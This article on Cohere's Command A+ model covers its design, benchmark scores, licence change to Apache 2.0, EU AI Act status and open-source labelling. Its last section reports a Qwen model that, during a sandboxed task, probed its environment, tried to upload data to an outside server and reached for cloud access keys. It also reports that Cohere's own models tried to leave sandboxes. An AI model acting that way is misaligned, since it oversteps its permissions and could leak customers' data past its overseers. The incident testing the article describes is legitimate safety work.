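Command A+ is Cohere's first mixture-of-experts model. Its experts are blocks of weights that stay separate inside a single model, unlike the experts in merging. According to Cohere Labs, the model has 128 of them. For each token, a small component called a router picks eight, and one further block processes every token, so only 25 billion weights are active at a time. The model also keeps Command A's 3:1 mix of attention layers.

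This design reduces calculation but not memory, because every expert must stay loaded in case the next token needs it. At 16 bits, 218 billion weights take 436 GB, and Cohere Labs lists eight H100s as the minimum. At 4 bits they would take 109 GB, which fits on two H100s. The actual size is somewhat larger because Cohere stores only the experts at 4 bits and keeps the attention layers at full precision.

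Such coarse rounding is risky for a model that reasons at length, because small errors build up over thousands of tokens. To reduce these errors, Cohere trained the 4-bit version to reproduce the full-precision model's probabilities, and the company says the remaining difference in quality is imperceptible. At equal precision, Command A+ generates text up to 63% faster than Command A Reasoning, and the 4-bit version is faster still.

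Command A+ accepts 128,000 tokens of input, half as many as Command A, which leaves less room for long documents. It can produce up to 64,000 tokens of output, compared with 8,000 for Command A.

Cohere reports large gains for Command A+ over Command A Reasoning. The score rose from 37% to 85% on τ²-Bench Telecom, which simulates technical support for phone customers, and from 3% to 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Opper's *Command A+*, a page from an AI software company, lists similar independent results of 81% and 25%. Command A+ also scored 75.1% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, where Command A Vision had scored 65.3%.

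### Did Command A+ beat "other leading open models"?

Cohere announced that Command A+ scored 37 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, "outperforming other leading open models". Artificial Analysis is a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results into one number.

The score is correct. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) placed the model level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It ranked Command A+ just above Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and also above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both open-weight models. But VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* reported that Command A+ trailed the latest open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai on general indexes and coding. Cohere's claim was therefore true of some leading open models but not of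 the strongest.

Command A+ had the best result of any model tested on one measure from Artificial Analysis. The test asks factual questions and records how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted it did not know. Command A+ avoided doing so on 86% of the questions it did not get right, but it answered only 9% of all the questions correctly. This implies about 9 right answers, 13 wrong ones and 78 without a definite answer for every 100 questions. Avoiding wrong answers is useful in a model that will mostly work from a customer's documents, but getting so few right is a serious limitation when a model has to rely on its own knowledge.

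By November 2026, Command A+'s score on the index had fallen to 6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Command A+*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the company had replaced most of the index's tests, including both that Cohere had highlighted, with harder ones. The model had not become worse, and the earlier score of 37 is not on the same scale as the 6.

Command A+ still compares poorly with other models on the new scale. It scores 6, while the median for open-weight models of similar size is 23, and Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives 26.0 for Mistral Large 4. Opper lists scores of 0% and 1% for Command A+ on the two coding tests in the new index. The measure of avoiding wrong answers makes up 5% of the index, so if the model's rate is still about 86%, that measure alone accounts for 4.3 of its 6 points. Its remaining advantage is speed, as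 it takes 3.5 minutes per task against a median of 13.5.

Cohere calls Command A+ the last model in the Command A family. It has since released other models under the North name, including a 30-billion-parameter model for programmers, described in Cohere's *North Mini Code*. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere* lists no Command model newer than Command A+.

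## The licence on the weights: non-commercial from 2024, Apache 2.0 from 2026

Cohere published the final weights of Command R, Command R+ and Command A, which were ready to use as assistants, but not the base models, training data or training code. The weights were free to download under CC-BY-NC, a non-commercial licence, with an acceptable use addendum listing forbidden uses. Businesses could pay for the hosted service or negotiate a commercial licence with Cohere's sales team.

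### What the licence allows

The licence lets anyone copy, share and adapt the weights for non-commercial purposes, which it defines as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Anyone who shares the weights must credit Cohere, mark any changes and include or link to the licence. A user who breaks the terms loses the licence, but regains it automatically by correcting the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

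The addendum makes these rights depend on a policy that Cohere keeps on a separate web page. The policy forbids uses such as harassment, fraud, sexual exploitation and the unlawful collection of personal data. It also forbids generating synthetic data for commercial purposes, for instance to train or benchmark another model. The licence does not specify which version of the page applies if Cohere edits it.

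A university laboratory studying how Command A handles Arabic grammar may run the model, train it further and publish the altered weights for free. However, Creative Commons' *Modifying the CC licenses* explains that "non-commercial" depends on the purpose of the use, not the type of user, so a university study that a bank commissions to improve its own chatbot could fall outside the licence. The addendum also forbids creating intentionally false claims and makes no exception for research, so a laboratory that has the model write fake news to test a detector may be in breach.

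The espresso-machine wholesaler from the earlier example wants to run Command A on its own servers for its staff. The assistant would give the firm a commercial advantage by saving it time and money, even though nobody pays to use it, so the wholesaler almost certainly needs a paid licence. The non-commercial licence has no exception for trials, so it is doubtful that it allows even a week of testing before a purchase.

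It is less clear whether the restriction applies to the models' output. In *Question*, mrfakename, a user of Hugging Face, the website where Cohere publishes its weights, asked whether a firm that could not host one of the models commercially could still use its output commercially. A representative of Cohere For AI, the earlier name of Cohere Labs, replied that the restriction covered both, and that the sales team could grant exceptions. The licence does not clearly go that far. It covers the weights and anything "derived from or based upon" them, but leaves open whether that includes, for example, an email the model drafts. The addendum covers outputs that are "synthetic data", but does not define the term.

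A start-up needs Cohere's agreement to tune Command A for law firms and sell the result. It is less clear whether the start-up needs agreement to give the tuned weights away and charge only for support, because it would receive no money for the weights but might be sharing them mainly to win customers.

### Research with the weights

Nvidia researchers tested R+ and 16 other models on RULER, a long-text test that Cohere also used for Command A. In *RULER* (2024), Hsieh, Sun and colleagues set the minimum acceptable score at the level an older Meta model achieved on short texts. R+ stayed above that score only up to 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised context window.

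*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio et al., 2024) measured how much performance Command R and R+ lost in different languages when their weights were stored at lower precision. In Japanese, automatic tests showed an average drop of 1.7%, while human raters using realistic prompts reported a drop of 16.0%. The researchers worked at Cohere and did not need the public licence, but outsiders can repeat the experiment only because they can download the weights. Customers of a hosted service cannot choose how the vendor stores them.

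### The argument over non-commercial weights

The argument for a non-commercial licence is that it lets researchers examine a model that ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, while Cohere can still charge the businesses that provide its income. Without the non-commercial limit, a large cloud company could host the model in competition with Cohere and pay it nothing.

In *License*, a discussion on Hugging Face, some users asked Cohere to switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, another permissive licence, because CC-BY-NC is not open source. Open source includes the freedom to use something for any purpose, which CC-BY-NC does not allow. Cohere did not dispute this, but replied that it had released the weights specifically for non-commercial experiments. It had based its terms on CC-BY-NC, it said, because people already knew Creative Commons licences and other developers had used them for AI models.

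Restrictive terms also deter users. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Willison, argued that they make a company's IT department more likely to reject a model. He was referring to Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, whose licences allow most commercial use, so the argument applies even more strongly to Cohere's non-commercial licence. Cohere says businesses can contact its sales team, which is reasonable for a bank but does little for a programmer who does not yet know whether a project will make money.

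Cohere's point about familiarity is also the best available reply to the complaint that "non-commercial" is vague, because many people have years of experience with the term. However, most of that experience is with photographs, music and text, which are often used publicly. With language models, difficult cases such as internal use, trials and outputs are common.

Copyright may not protect weights at all, because a computer calculates them during training and no person writes them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, leaves open the possibility that weights are "free by their nature". Creative Commons licences are weak if copyright doesn't apply. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a copy of Creative Commons' guidance, explains that they do not impose contractual limits on a work with no underlying copyright. Cohere's version keeps the standard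 clause saying that the licence does not restrict anything a person could lawfully do without permission.

If a court ruled that weights have no protection, the ban on commercial use could lose its force. Cohere could still try to rely on the separate European right that protects databases, which the licence also covers. It could also argue that people who download the weights from its page enter a contract, because they have to accept the terms first, but this would not help against someone who got a copy elsewhere without accepting them. The uncertainty probably helps Cohere, because few companies would build a product on an untested legal theory to avoid paying for a licence.

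The addendum also conflicts with Creative Commons' own rules, which do not allow anyone who adds restrictions to one of its licences to keep using the Creative Commons name for it. Creative Commons' *Things to consider after CC licensing* explains that custom terms cause confusion and that users have to work out how they differ from the standard ones. Cohere nevertheless titled its document "Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0 International Public License with Acceptable Use Addendum". The title does announce the addition, and Creative Commons accepts that it cannot prohibit side agreements. The rule concerns the name, so a breach would not make the terms invalid. Still, the addendum has caused confusion. Command A's download page, Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-a-03-2025*, is labelled only "cc-by-nc-4.0", and one user in the *License* discussion had to ask what the addendum was.

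### What a licence can do about misuse

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove much of its safety training by training it further. Unlike with its hosted service, Cohere cannot see this happen or switch off the copy. The licence gives Cohere only a legal claim. It can tell an offender that the licence has ended, ask a website to take down a harmful version, or sue.

These measures work against people who can be identified and have something to lose. A lawyer's letter might stop a company that sells a harassment tool built on Command A, but it will not stop an anonymous fraudster, who is already breaking laws that carry heavier penalties than a breach of licence. The terms on synthetic data and commercial use probably affect more people's behaviour than the terms on violence or fraud, because they forbid things that law-abiding companies want to do.

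### How an openness index rated Command A Reasoning

The European Open Source AI Index, or OSAI Index, examined Command A Reasoning, the step-by-step variant from August 2025. Its entry, *Command A*, covers 14 items. These are the findings as of September 2025:

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Base model data | No information on sources |
| Final model data | No information on sources |
| Base model weights | Not available |
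| Final model weights | Available after accepting the licence |
| Training code | Not available |
| Code documentation | None, as there is no code |
| Hardware architecture | Sparsely documented |
| Preprint | None |
| Peer-reviewed paper | None known |
| Model card | Covers some aspects, but not training data or tuning methods |
| Datasheet | None |
| Software package | Available through Ollama, a program for running models |
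| API | Available after signing up |
| Licence | CC-BY-NC plus the acceptable use policy |

The finding on preprints needs correcting, because Cohere had published a long technical report on Command A in April 2025, and the model's download page links to it. The report predates Command A Reasoning and does not cover its extra training, so the entry is defensible if it applies only to that variant. But readers who look up "Command A" in the index will wrongly conclude that Cohere had published no account of how it built the model. The note on peer-reviewed papers refers to Command R+, which suggests that the index's editors copied it from an older entry. These errors don't change the overall picture, since Cohere had released neither the training code nor the base model.

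### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on those models. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act exempts open-source models from these duties, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

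CC-BY-NC models do not qualify, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out licences that, for example, limit use to non-commercial purposes. Cohere's approach also fails a second condition, because the guidelines count free academic use combined with paid commercial use as monetising the model. The addendum alone might have been less of a problem. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, which could cover the addendum's rules on violence but hardly its rule on commercial synthetic data.

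The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models on the EU market by then, such as R+ and Command A, have until August 2027 to comply.

Command A+ probably does qualify. Apache 2.0 allows all the uses the Commission requires, and the weights are free. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active weight for each token, so with 25 billion active weights Command A+ would reach the threshold after

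10²⁵ / (6 × 25 × 10⁹) ≈ 67 trillion tokens

Cohere is unlikely to have used that many. Even so, the exemption does not cover the other duties to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of the training data. The Commission reasons that an open-source licence does not necessarily reveal much about either.

### Command A+ and the change to Apache 2.0

On 20 May 2026, Cohere released Command A+ under Apache 2.0. The wholesaler can run the model for its staff, and the start-up can sell a tuned version, without asking or paying Cohere. Both may use the model's answers to train other models. They mainly have to keep the copyright notices, include the licence and mark the files they change. The earlier licence excluded patent rights, but Apache 2.0 grants them for any patents that Cohere's contribution would infringe. Cohere's usage policy still applies to customers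 who rent the model from the company.

The Apache 2.0 licence was new for the Command family, but Cohere had already released Aya, a multilingual model, under it by 2024.

Cohere (2026) gave sovereignty as its main reason, meaning that governments and companies should control the AI they depend on. Its co-founder Nick Frosst wrote that organisations should "own their intelligence layer instead of renting it". Customers could only rent access to the first Command model. In the announcement, Cohere also promised customers that they would face no licensing restrictions and would not depend on a single vendor.

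Frosst has also given a more commercial reason. He said that releasing weights puts the models in the hands of consumers, whom Cohere otherwise hardly reaches because it sells mainly to large organisations (McLauchlan, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Its flagship product is now North, the workspace for AI agents. If customers pay for North, Cohere loses less in sales by giving a model away, and the free model may attract buyers.

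Competition probably mattered too, although Cohere did not mention it as a reason. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Artificial Analysis ranked below Command A+, already had an Apache 2.0 licence. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before March 2026, and calls them "capable and cheap". Many of them also have permissive licences. A company had little reason to start by negotiating a Command A licence with Cohere's sales team when it could use one of these models instead.

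### Is Command A+ open source?

Cohere calls Command A+ "open-source", as does Cohere Labs on the model card. The label is correct if judged by the licence alone.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* asks for more. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and developers must release three things that make this possible in practice:

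- the weights
- the complete code used to train and run the system
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

Under the third requirement, a developer must provide a complete description of all the data, including how it was obtained, selected and filtered, and list all public sources and all data available from third parties. The developer does not have to publish the data itself. Cohere could not satisfy the definition by calling only the weights open source, because the definition applies the same requirements to "open source weights".

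Cohere's documentation describes its data in much more general terms, without enough detail for anyone to assemble an equivalent collection. It lists publicly available information, datasets that Cohere made with human annotators or by automatic means, and data from specialised vendors. Cohere may also use customers' inputs from its hosted service, with identifying details removed, if their settings and its terms allow it. Cohere says it removes duplicates and filters out harmful or low-quality material.

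Cohere has also published the summary that EU law requires. Version 1 of its *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) is dated 31 July 2026, ten weeks after the model's release and two days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers. The summary has a different purpose from the Open Source Initiative's requirement. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that it is meant to help people exercise their rights, for example over copyright and personal data. An author can use such a summary to look for signs that a developer used a book, but an engineer could not rebuild the model from it. Cohere provides code for running Command A+ but not for training it.

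Command A+ therefore does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, the software entrepreneur Peter Zaitsev criticised that definition as "one size fits all" and preferred a spectrum of openness. On such a spectrum, Command A+ is well ahead of Command A because anyone can use it commercially, but users know little more about its training data. "Open-weight model under Apache 2.0" is a more exact description, and Cohere uses "open-weight" in the same announcement.

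### Support for open weights, and a warning about them

In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter supporting American open-weight models. McLauchlan reports that it had more than 50 signatures by the time Cohere joined as the only signatory headquartered in Canada. Frosst wrote that people who use the technology need to control it, and that Cohere would keep releasing open-weight and open-source models. The letter also warned against "misappropriation" of American models through distillation, or training one model on another's output. It called for targeted legal and commercial measures instead of restrictions on open models. Cohere had banned commercial synthetic data in its own licence for a similar purpose, but gave up that protection for Command A+.

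Three months later, Cohere warned companies about open-weight models from developers they had no reason to trust. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Cohere had tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but it then looked through a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The sandbox blocked the attempt. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

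Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, but noted that a service handling 10 million agent steps a week could still have up to 100 cases. It then gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to contact an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Because the command had already been started for the model, these percentages don't show how often it would do this in normal use.

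Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) reports that outside researchers favoured an innocent explanation. If Alibaba's training environments regularly saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere. Ivan Zhang, another Cohere co-founder, agreed that intent was hard to judge and said Cohere's own models had also tried to get out of their sandboxes. The innocent explanation is more plausible, since the model sent only a test string. Cohere also had an interest in the story because it is a rival of Alibaba, as Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes.

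The warning is still useful, because an accidental upload can leak a customer's data as easily as a deliberate one. But it also undermines Cohere's advertising for Command A+, which in May promised "zero hidden backdoors" and full visibility into the model's behaviour. Willison had argued about other open-weight models that nobody can conclusively rule out a backdoor while the training data is secret. The same applies to Command A+, so its customers have to trust Cohere about the training. They can, however, run the model on a machine with no internet access, as Cohere did with Alibaba's.
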